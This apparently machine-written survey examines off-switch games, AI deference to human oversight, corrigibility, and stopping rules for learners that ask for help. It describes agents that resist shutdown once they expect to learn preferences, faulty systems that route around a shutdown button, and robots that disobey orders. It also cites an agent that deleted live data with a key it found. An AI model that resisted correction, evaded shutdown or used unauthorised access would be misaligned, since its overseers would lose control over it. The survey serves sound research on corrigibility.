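How often a person errs also depends on the question. Alice knows her own tastes, so her errors may be mostly slips. A person judging whether an agent is competent can't observe that skill directly, and may be wrong much more often. In the deployment example, asking has no net benefit once the person's error rate reaches 2/11.5, or about 17%.

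### Which mistakes matter most

Neth's example gives Alice the same chance of error whether she would love the hotel or barely notice the difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model in which people err mainly when little is at stake. Their "noisily rational" human allows the action with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from deferring is

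σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

A correction occurs when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections aren't random. It depends on the robot's uncertainty and on how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. In one example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it is nearly certain what to do and the toddler's use of the switch would have little to do with how well it was driving.

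Under this model, the confident Rob can gain by asking even if Alice makes many more mistakes. With β = 5, she chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when the hotel is worth 10 or −10 to her, but only about once in 8,000 times when it is worth 45. Her overall error rate is about 6.3%, five times the threshold in Neth's version, yet asking is still worth about 40.2, slightly more than booking. A learner can therefore have more reason to defer to a person who errs mostly on close calls than to one who makes fewer mistakes at random.

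Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption that the robot's belief is normally distributed. They represent a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, which makes the problem an ordinary game between rational players. They show that the robot's choice depends on just five quantities: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of those two cases. If *v* is the chance of a mistaken veto and *w* the chance of a mistaken approval, deferring is worth (1 − *v*)*A* − *wB*. The robot should act without asking when

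*vA* > (1 − *w*)*B*.

Mistaken vetoes and mistaken approvals have very different effects on the value of asking. For the confident Rob, *A* is 40.5 and *B* is 0.5, so a 2% chance of a mistaken veto makes asking worse than booking, even if Alice never approves a hotel she would dislike. If she approves everything, asking is worth exactly the same as booking. Rob would therefore rather have a reviewer who approves everything than an overcautious one, while someone worried about accidents would prefer the overcautious one. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, but this doesn't show which kind of reviewer they are, since careful people would do the same if nearly every request were fine.

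Wängberg and colleagues' formula multiplies an average error rate by an average value. This is correct only if, within the good actions and within the bad ones, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake, though they present their result as covering any pattern of human error. For the noisily rational Alice above, the formula gives 38.8 as the value of asking, so Rob would wrongly decide not to ask.

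### Learning what the person wants from their choices

In these versions, the robot starts with a belief about *U*. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot forms that belief. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, which here is a set of choices, and the other player acts on it. In the paper's example, a person who likes risotto compares pairs of recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses these comparisons to estimate how much the person would like any amount. It then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the best known one, or propose the new one and wait.

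The person is boundedly rational, which in the main version means that random noise affects each choice, so that mistakes are likeliest between options of similar value. Benavoli and colleagues prove four results:

- If the person is rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If the person is rational and the robot is certain, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives.
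- If the person is boundedly rational and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If the person is boundedly rational and the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on the size of the noise and of the uncertainty.

When people make mistakes, a robot must be uncertain to defer to them, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. A robot that produces a single best estimate of what someone wants, with no measure of doubt, will behave as if it were certain, however poor the estimate is. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, such a robot never deferred. Three others that tracked their uncertainty by different approximations deferred in some cases, and their results differed little. These simulations are evidence about agents that choose by maximising expected utility. As Neth points out, nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such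 a rule.

Adding a penalty for communication changes the second result. A robot that is certain then never defers, even to a rational person, because the answer can't improve its decision and asking incurs the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for asking. They also prove that the person has no incentive to lie in a version where the person can report being unable to tell two options apart, since the robot is trying to maximise the person's own payoff. With random noise, a person could sometimes gain in a single round by misleading the robot, and for that version they assume honesty.

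Some of a person's apparent mistakes come from the way the robot asks. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options that they can't compare. They may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot sees the inconsistency and treats the person as boundedly rational, so it has less reason to defer. Developers commonly train language models on such forced choices, asking people which of two answers is better. Letting people reply that neither is better would avoid the problem, but would require a more complicated model of what they want.

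### How unsure should the learner be?

A designer might try to make a learner defer by keeping it permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this by making a robot treat its observations of a customer's preferences as noisier than they were. The robot's incentive to defer rose, but beyond a certain point its usefulness fell. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that gives too little weight to what it has learned is also bad at picking an action to propose.

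The game also leaves out other sources of information. If the robot could learn about *U* without the human, it might do best to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide. Most learners have such sources, and a learner that can run another test may prefer that to asking a person.

Another approach is to let the learner and the overseer find out from experience when asking is worthwhile. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, turn the single decision into a repeated one. At every step, the agent acts or asks, while the human trusts or oversees it. The human can intervene only if the agent has asked. They prove that, under certain conditions on the two players' rewards, an agent that gains by acting more independently can't make the human worse off by doing so. These conditions don't hold automatically. Overman and Bayati treat them as requirements for the system's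 designer, who sets the penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing.

In a simulated grid, an agent had a fixed route that crossed newly added lava. The simulated overseer didn't know the agent's goal and, when it intervened, chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava. Even so, the agent learned to ask, and the overseer to oversee, only near the lava, and the agent finished its task without touching it. An overseer can therefore be useful while knowing much less than the agent about the task, provided it recognises the danger. In a second experiment, two language models learned the roles of agent and overseer on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and safety violations fell. No person took part, so the experiment doesn't show how the arrangement copes with human error.

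*The Veto Variable* (2026) reduces the original game's conditions for deference to two. The agent's uncertainty about its objective must be calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and it must regard the human's interventions as sufficiently rational evidence about that objective. Neth doubts that designers can count on the first. If Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable, it may be right to overrule a fallible Alice. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would always check. Once the robot allows for human error, whether it checks depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences. Those beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify correctly as the preferences themselves. In an example Neth adapts from Russell, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn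 the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough that people would accept this, and thinks they might give the wrong answer, it will carry out the plan without asking.

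## When a learner wrongly believes it has nothing left to learn

A learner calculates the value of information from its own probabilities. If those are wrong, it can be unready for a job and still see no point in checking.

In the deployment example, the agent gains 10 from deploying if it is competent and loses 40 if it isn't. It starts out 95% sure that it is competent, which makes perfect information worth 2. It also believes that 80% of competent agents and 40% of incompetent ones pass each test, so each pass doubles the odds that it is competent. Five passes in a row raise those odds from 19:1 to 608:1, a probability of 99.8%. By the agent's estimate, perfect information is now worth only 40/609, or about 0.07.

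But suppose this agent could be incompetent only because of a gap that its tests don't cover. For example, a coding agent's exercises might all involve small Python functions, while its job includes changing live databases. An agent with the gap would pass 80% of the tests, just like one without it, so the five passes are no evidence of whether this agent is competent.

| After five passes | By the agent's own figures | In fact |
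|---|---|---|
| Probability of competence | 99.8% | 95% |
| Value of perfect information | 0.07 | 2 |
| Value of deploying at once | 9.92 | 7.5 |
| Value of paying 1 for an examiner first | 8.98 | 8.5 |

Hiring an examiner who charges 1 and would find the gap would raise the agent's true expected payoff from 7.5 to 8.5. But the agent expects hiring the examiner to lower its payoff from 9.92 to 8.98, so it refuses, as it would have after only two passes.

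More tests of the same kind make the error worse. Agents with and without the gap both pass 16 out of 20 on average, but this agent would take that score as odds of more than 15,000 to 1 that it is competent. Its hypotheses leave out the true one, that an incompetent agent might pass 80% of the tests, so more data cannot lead it to the truth. Such a set of hypotheses is called a **misspecified model**.

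Adding that hypothesis helps, but only a little if the agent gives it a low starting probability. If the agent starts with a 10% probability that its tests would miss the gap, then after five passes it values perfect information at about 0.27. That value never falls below about 0.21, however many tests the agent passes, so a check that takes little enough effort always remains worthwhile. But to accept the examiner after five passes, the agent would have needed to start with a probability of about 47%.

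### Fully updated deference

The problem of fully updated deference arises in the off-switch game once an agent has nothing left to learn about what people want. If the agent can learn this by watching people, it may have a reason to resist being switched off even while it still has more to learn.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem using the example of an AI that makes office supplies. When people reach for the off switch, the AI has narrowed down what they want to either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. Suppose making the right item is worth 100, making the wrong one is worth 0, and people would achieve 60 without the AI. Letting them switch it off is then better than guessing, which is worth 50 on average. But if the AI could stay on, find out which item they want at a loss of 5, and then make it, it would get 95,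 so it has a reason to resist being switched off.

The AI doesn't need to have learned the answer yet, as long as it expects to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put forward the argument, explains in the same essay that an agent stops exploring when more information is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. Decision theory recommends this stopping rule. Once the agent stops exploring, it acts as if its goal were fixed. An agent that expects to reach this point has a reason to protect itself now.

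Supporters of uncertain agents have replied that this isn't a strong argument against building them. If an agent's hypotheses include a person's true preferences, and it still objects to being switched off after learning all it can, it is probably right that switching it off would be bad for the person. If the hypotheses don't include those preferences, the designers chose badly, which is a separate problem. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell similarly argues that the AI in the example is dangerous only because its designers gave zero probability to everything people might want except a few kinds of office supplies. He adds that a near miss would be tolerable, since people who got 99.9% of what they could have had would probably still be much better off than they would be without the agent. Yudkowsky answers that any rule people now know how to write would end up far from human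 values.

The reply does show that uncertainty isn't what causes the harm. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, and the reply doesn't cover that case. After updating, an agent with the wrong hypotheses can be as confident as one with the right hypotheses, just as agents with and without the gap pass the same tests. People therefore can't tell from an agent's confidence whether its hypotheses are right.

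The objection doesn't show that uncertain agents are worse than agents with fixed goals. An uncertain agent may still ask for permission while it has a lot to learn, and how long it does so depends on how easily it can learn without asking. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered evidence about how easy that would be, or about how closely a rule that people could actually write would match human values.

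An agent may also be unable to learn what people want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it has to infer. It measures performance by **regret**, the shortfall from the best achievable result. In some of these games, an adversary reacts to earlier rounds and the person has fewer possible actions than possible preferences, so their actions can't reliably signal every preference. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds for every learning algorithm. If the person has two possible actions, regret is at least *T*/6 after *T* rounds. Being unable to learn the person's preferences doesn't restore the agent's reason to defer, because an agent that expects no more useful evidence will still act on its best guess.

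### A wrong sign in the rewards

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives simple examples of what a designer's mistake can do. In one, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value applies. The person recommends an action, and the system decides whether to follow the advice. In 90% of cases, the system has the right formula for the person's rewards. In the other 10%, a sign error in the formula makes the system value the gamble at 2 or 54.

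The faulty system always gambles, because both of those values are higher than 1. The error coincides with the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even with the best possible advice, the person's average payoff is −1.05.

Adding a shutdown button that the system can ignore doesn't help. The system's model allows for people occasionally giving random orders. Since continuing is the best choice under its formula in both cases, the system treats an order to shut down as random and learns nothing from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' results about deference don't apply here, because they assume that the system correctly infers what the person wants.

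Carey then considers a system whose programming forces it to shut down on request. The person can now get an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the system gambles anyway. But if the system can reach the gamble by a route that avoids the shutdown button, the faulty version takes that route, and the average is negative again.

Changing the rewards doesn't reliably solve this. If the system gets a large reward for shutting down, it will shut down even when it is working properly, and the person gains nothing. Another method, utility indifference, gives the system as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the shutdown button slightly lowers the system's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for example by letting the system reuse the button's parts.

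Carey chose the numbers and games to illustrate these failures, so they show that the failures can happen, not how often they do. Carey notes that a wrong set of initial beliefs can cause the same trouble as the sign error, and that the original guarantee holds only if the system is uncertain about everything that could matter.

### When disobedience pays

A designer can also leave out something people care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and either follows it or does something else. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates the person's preferences from their past orders.

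Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that a robot follows an order. They prove that if the robot's model is correct and the person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that sometimes disobeys can do better than one that always obeys. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the orders it gets. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders. When the person was less rational, the robot had more to gain from disobeying in the long run, but it learned more slowly because the orders were poorer evidence.

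The advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves something out. A robot of this kind follows an order only if the order would be the best choice under some set of preferences it can represent. Suppose a coding agent assumes that its owner cares only about speed and low cost. The owner tells it to change a database using the slower and more expensive of two methods, because that method can be undone. No weighting of speed and cost explains the order, so the agent treats it as a mistake.

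In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

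The paper also proposes a way for the robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot begins with a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each order, it finds the preferences that would make that order most likely and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under those preferences. If its model is adequate, the actions should nearly always match, because it is fitting the preferences to a single order. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

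Carey points out that the check can fail if the robot's model of the world is also wrong. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial period, it sees the person choose this action every time and predicts their choices perfectly. Once the trial ends, it carries out the bad version. Like the tests in the deployment example, the check can't reveal a difference that the robot has no way to represent.

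### Sign-off as a fixed requirement

Carey would prefer a shutdown module small and simple enough to verify, and one that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Carey's work, describes this as an extra line of defence, needed even if a system learns its goals from people. Human sign-off can work the same way if it is required regardless of what the learner believes about its own competence.

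Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that a fixed rule of this kind can protect the person. They consider a system that a person can tell to shut down, and count a neutral outcome as 0. The system must be obedient, meaning that it always shuts down when told to. It must also ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they order a shutdown whenever continuing is worse than stopping, given the information they have. Finally, it must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down has an expected value of at least 0.

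Under these conditions, the person's expected outcome is at least 0. The person orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the system complies. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth at least 0. The proof doesn't use the system's own estimate of how useful the person's oversight is. In the deployment example, an agent that needed the examiner's approval would have a true expected payoff of 8.5, even though it expected to do better without the examiner.

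This guarantee is fairly weak, since a system that always shuts down could meet it. It also depends on the person as well as the system, and someone with poor information may have to order many unnecessary shutdowns to count as vigilant. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it doesn't rule out all manipulation. The system could influence a person's mood, or their instructions about other matters, if it did enough good to make up for the harm.

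The main drawback is that the person has to supervise the system constantly. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that this becomes impractical as the number of AI systems grows, and that people may be too slow to check every action in advance. Whether sign-off is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose every agent that has passed five tests must pay 1 for an examiner, and deploying an incompetent agent loses 40. If the tests are sound, the requirement wastes about 0.93 per agent, so it is worthwhile only if at least 48% of these agents have tests that would miss a gap. If deploying an incompetent agent loses 400, that threshold drops to 1.8%.

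The requirement also needs to work when the agent estimates that it would do better without it. Carey and Everitt found that no existing algorithm gave a system an incentive to accept correction across the simple examples researchers had proposed. Designers can enforce sign-off from outside, such as by withholding access to a live system until a person confirms that the agent is ready. But this can fail, as in the PocketOS accident, where the agent deleted the live data with a key it had found in an unrelated file.

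### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that asks a mentor for help when its situation is unfamiliar. At each step, the learner either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The learner never sees these chances, so it learns only from the mentor. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all *T* steps minus the learner's.

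The learner needs some way to apply what it has learned to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action in situation *x*, and μ(*x*, *a*) the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe there. Then, for some constant *L* and any other situation *x*′,

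|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · (distance between *x* and *x*′).

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. In that case, the possible situations fall into many small regions, each with a different right action. A learner that seldom asks never gets help in most regions, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and the risks accumulate.

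A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy comes from a known set that is simple enough to learn when mistakes aren't catastrophic. The learner mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and occasionally asks the mentor at random. Before acting, it also checks whether it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar situation. If it hasn't, it asks. The standard algorithm limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. As *T* grows, the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks approach zero.

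This learner's decisions don't depend on a reward formula or on estimates of value, including the value of asking, so a sign error like the one in Carey's example can't stop it from asking. It also never has to decide that it has finished learning, because it asks less often as it meets fewer new situations.

The original guarantee covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a learner that must also do its job well, in an environment that is never reset and where mistakes can be permanent. Without help, such a learner might have to choose between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to none. If it can ask a mentor, its average reward per step approaches the mentor's.

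The number of questions grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2) in the original result and (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) in the later one, where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table gives the share of steps on which the learner asks a question when *T* is one million. It omits the formulas' other factors, so only the pattern is meaningful.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Original result | Later result |
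|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

In realistic settings, *n* would be large, and the learner would ask almost constantly for a very long time. With *n* = 10, the share given by the later formula doesn't fall to 1% until the learner has taken 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

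The guarantee also compares the learner only with its mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor may be careless too. And it assumes that the learner can observe its situation fully and measure similarity perfectly. A live database and a disposable copy might differ only in their address. If the learner's similarity measure gives the address little weight, the live database will look familiar and the learner won't ask. So a mistake in the model can still stop the learner from asking, but only if the mistake is about which situations are alike.

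Detecting unfamiliar situations is difficult in practice. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level.

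Two simpler rules did better, with moderate success. In one, the agent asked when it gave no action a high probability, and in the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed probability helped because an agent that misses the coin spends longer in the level and so is more likely to ask. This works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. An agent with a dangerous mistaken goal might do damage before it asked.

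Plaut also reports a theoretical result for a learner that has no mentor to ask but can fall back on a safe action with a reward of 0. The learner always takes the safe action in situations too unlike those it trained on. In more familiar situations, it tries its usual policy and stops using it wherever the results are bad. The longer the learner is due to run, the wider the range of situations it can safely explore. Its average regret approaches zero if rewards change gradually from one situation to the next and the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The second condition may not hold if the learner's actions affect which situations it faces next.

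Language models can also be told to quit when they are unsure. Plaut and collaborators tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved software tools, and another model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them when to quit, such as when they couldn't rule out negative consequences, raised it by 0.40 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. The experiment didn't establish whether the option to quit made the difference or whether any instruction to be careful would have worked as well.

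## Experiments in which the learner decides when to stop gathering data

The agent in the deployment example knew how often competent and incompetent agents pass its tests. Most learners have no such figures, and must estimate from past lessons how much another would help. Researchers have tried this with classifiers, simulated robots, language-model assistants and agents that set their own goals. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers, unlike the learner, knew the right answer, so they could check whether the learner had stopped at a good time.

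### Classifiers that choose their own examples

In active learning, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) helps choose its own training data. It starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. From the pool, it picks the examples it estimates will improve it most, often the ones it classifies with the least confidence. People label these, the classifier trains on them, and the cycle repeats until something stops it.

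Active learning is meant to save labels, but testing the classifier on a separate set of examples to decide when to stop requires more of them. Testing it on the examples it has already used avoids this but gives misleading results. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues, 2019) explains that the classifier picked those examples because they were informative, so they don't resemble the ones it will classify later.

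Kottke and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two overlapping groups of points on a line. Testing the classifier on its own labelled points underestimated its accuracy when those points lay close to the boundary between the groups, and overestimated it when they lay far away. Testing on only a few examples is also unreliable. The best possible classifier for this problem is right about 93% of the time, so it would get a perfect score on five random examples about 71% of the time. Kottke and colleagues tried five ways of estimating accuracy without extra labels, and none was reliable even on this simple problem.

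Most stopping rules for active learning therefore rely on indirect signs. *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2021) sorts the earlier rules into three types. Accuracy rules estimate the error from recently labelled or unlabelled examples. Confidence rules stop the labelling when the classifier's predictions have high confidence. Stability rules stop it when new labels no longer change the classifier or its predictions.

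Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021) ran the first large comparison of such rules, testing 13 on nine datasets with 30 random splits of each. The classifier started with at least 10 labels and requested 10 more per round. The table describes six of the rules, as tested on linear support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate categories with a flat boundary. The correlation given for each rule is between the quantity it monitors and the classifier's true accuracy.

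| The classifier stops when | Type | Tests in which it stopped | Correlation with accuracy | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its last few versions agree almost perfectly on a fixed set of examples | Stability | 100% | 0.85 | Near the plateau |
| No prediction on the unlabelled pool has changed since the last round | Stability | 100% | 0.73 | Near the plateau |
| Its uncertainty across the pool is very low | Confidence | 83% | 0.69 | Late |
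| It is nearly certain even about the hardest example | Confidence | 11% | 0.47 | Erratic |
| It gets 90% of a new batch right before training on it | Accuracy | 89% | 0.53 | Erratic |
| Its confidence in its wrong answers falls for three rounds running | Confidence | 100% | 0.08 | Early |

The two stability rules were the most dependable. Several confidence rules often failed to stop, even with the loosest thresholds their inventors suggested. One likely reason is that real categories overlap. In Kottke and colleagues' example, a point midway between the groups is equally likely to belong to either, and a good classifier will remain uncertain about it however many labels it gets. A rule that requires certainty on every example will therefore never be met, but predictions can stop changing even when some of them remain uncertain.

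No rule was best for every purpose, because the right time to stop depends on the stakes. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues measure the total cost of a stopping point as

(1 − *a*)*mn* + *jl*,

where *a* is the classifier's accuracy when it stops, *m* the cost of a mistake, *n* the number of predictions it will make in its working life, *j* the number of labels used and *l* the cost of a label. In one of their examples, a classifier reads 336,000 mammograms, a mistake costs $10,742 on average and a label costs $13.60. One extra percentage point of accuracy is then worth about $36 million, or 2.7 million labels, so stopping late wastes very little by comparison. Two confidence rules that tend to stop late were among the best here. In another example, an advertiser makes 2,000 predictions, loses $20 on each mistake and pays $1 per label. A percentage point is worth only 400 labels, and the two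 stability rules did best.

The ranking also depended on the type of classifier. With a small neural network, the rule based on agreement between versions never stopped on one dataset, and the accuracy rule replaced it as the best choice when labels and mistakes were about equally important. All the classifiers were small and simple by current standards, so the results are better evidence about kinds of stopping rule than about which rule to use today.

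#### A bound on the change in error

Most of these rules have little theory behind them. Ishibashi and Hino derived a stability rule from a mathematical bound. It applies to Bayesian learners, which keep a probability distribution over possible versions of the predictor and update it after each label. Let *D* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before a new label. Ishibashi and Hino prove that the label can't have raised the learner's expected error by more than *r* times the range of possible errors. In an equivalent form of their formula, *r* is the solution of

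(1 + *r*) ln(1 + *r*) − *r* = *D*.

When *D* is small, *r* is roughly the square root of 2*D*. If a label shifts the learner's beliefs by *D* = 0.005, for example, the error can have risen by at most about a tenth of its range. Swapping the two distributions gives a similar limit on how far the error can have fallen. The rule adds the two limits and divides the sum by its value early in training. The learner stops when this "error ratio" falls below a threshold between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't require the examples to be a random sample, which matters because an active learner chooses its own.

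Ishibashi and Hino tested the rule on 12 combinations of model and dataset. In 11 of them, the correlation between the error ratio and the true error was above 0.9. In the other, the error fell and then rose as the learner gathered more data. The bound limits the size of a change in error, so the ratio doesn't show whether the learner is getting better or worse. This would be a serious weakness for a learner like Choi and colleagues' coding model, which improved at repairing people's bugs and then declined.

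The rule also needed a different threshold for each type of model, from 0.01 to 0.3. With a deep neural network, the ratio levelled off at about 0.2, so the learner stopped when the threshold was 0.2 but not when it was 0.15 or 0.1.

Even when a stability rule works as intended, it detects only that learning has stalled. Kottke and colleagues point out that a classifier that always requests labels for its least certain cases may never explore some regions of the data. Its predictions can then be confident and stable but wrong, and neither a confidence rule nor a stability rule would reveal the problem.

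### Robots taught by demonstration

A robot that learns a task by watching a person doesn't know how the person would score its performance, so it can't measure its own error directly, even on familiar cases. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) developed a stopping rule for this situation in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The robot considers many scoring systems that the person might have in mind, and stops when its behaviour would be good enough under nearly all of them.

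Each possible scoring system is a reward function, which gives every situation a value. Trinh and colleagues assume that this value is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a square on a map is the goal or a hazard. The robot has to infer the weights. It assumes that the person usually picks good actions, with a probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s* of

exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / ∑ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *b*)).

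Here, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a* and then acting optimally, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks the best action. After each demonstration, the robot does the following:

1. It samples a large number of reward functions, drawing those that explain the demonstrations well more often than those that don't.
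2. It finds the policy, or way of choosing actions, that is best under the most probable reward function. This is the policy it would use if it stopped now.
3. It calculates the regret of that policy under every sampled reward function.
4. It sorts these regrets and takes one near the top of the list as an upper bound.
5. It stops if the bound is no higher than a threshold set by the person. Otherwise, it asks for another demonstration.

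The regret in the third step is

(*V*\* − *V*robot) / (*V*\* − *V*random),

where *V*\*, *V*robot and *V*random are the expected rewards of the best possible policy, the robot's policy and a policy of acting at random. A regret of 0 means that the robot's policy is as good as possible, and a regret of 1 means that it is no better than acting at random. This scale lets a person set a threshold such as 0.3 without knowing anything about the units of reward.

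The fourth step allows for two kinds of uncertainty. The robot needs a bound that its regret has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. With 1,000 samples, it uses the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th, because the samples might be unrepresentative by chance. This gives it 95% confidence that the bound isn't too low.

#### How well the robot judged itself

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments: a grid of squares, a road with traffic, a lunar landing, and an arm-like reaching task that required moving smoothly and avoiding lava. They compared it with two simpler rules. Under the convergence rule, the robot stopped when its policy hadn't changed for a set number of demonstrations. Under the validation rule, it set aside some demonstrations and stopped when its policy matched all the ones it had set aside. The researchers measured each rule by its F1 score,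 which is 1 if the robot declares itself ready exactly when its regret is below the threshold.

In the grid and on the road, the new rule scored close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer still, but was much less accurate. In the other two environments, the new rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative. It was also more accurate than both, though only its advantage over the convergence rule was statistically significant.

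The convergence rule is a stability rule, much like those that did best for classifiers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it fails here because several demonstrations in a row may convey nearly the same information, leaving the policy unchanged while the robot still has a lot to learn. The two experiments also used different measures of success. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues wanted to know whether more labels were worth paying for, so a rule that stopped at a plateau did well. Trinh and colleagues wanted to know whether the robot had reached a set standard, and performance can level off below that standard.

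The new rule also needs far fewer demonstrations than earlier methods with a similar purpose. Those methods would have needed between 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in the grid. In a small grid, the new bound came close to zero after five or six. Part of the saving comes from assuming that the teacher is roughly rational, which lets the robot infer more from each action. The rule tolerated some bad teaching, with the robot wrongly declaring itself ready less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrations were poor.

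The robot needed about 13% fewer demonstrations when it could choose the situation for the next one. It chose the situation in which its possible regret was greatest, which is close to the idea of studying whatever matters most to the coming decision. However, its stopping rule doesn't weigh the benefit of another demonstration against the teacher's time. The robot continues until it meets a fixed standard, even if that takes more effort than it is worth, and then stops, even if one more demonstration would improve it a great deal.

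In a user study, 11 people taught the robot in the grid and on the road, without knowing which rule was in use.

| | New rule | Convergence rule | Validation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating of the result, out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Road: share of situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Road: average rating of the result, out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

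The reduction in teaching was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings weren't. People needed to give over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, probably because they chose informative situations rather than random ones. They also made mistakes, even when following scoring systems they had designed. On average, 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% on the road did not show the best action.

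#### The case for letting the robot decide

Trinh and colleagues argue that the robot should judge whether it has learned enough, because people often can't tell by looking whether its policy, or the reward function it has inferred, matches what the teacher wanted. If the robot can assess itself, the teacher doesn't have to guess how many demonstrations are enough. The teacher still sets the standard by choosing the threshold and the level of confidence.

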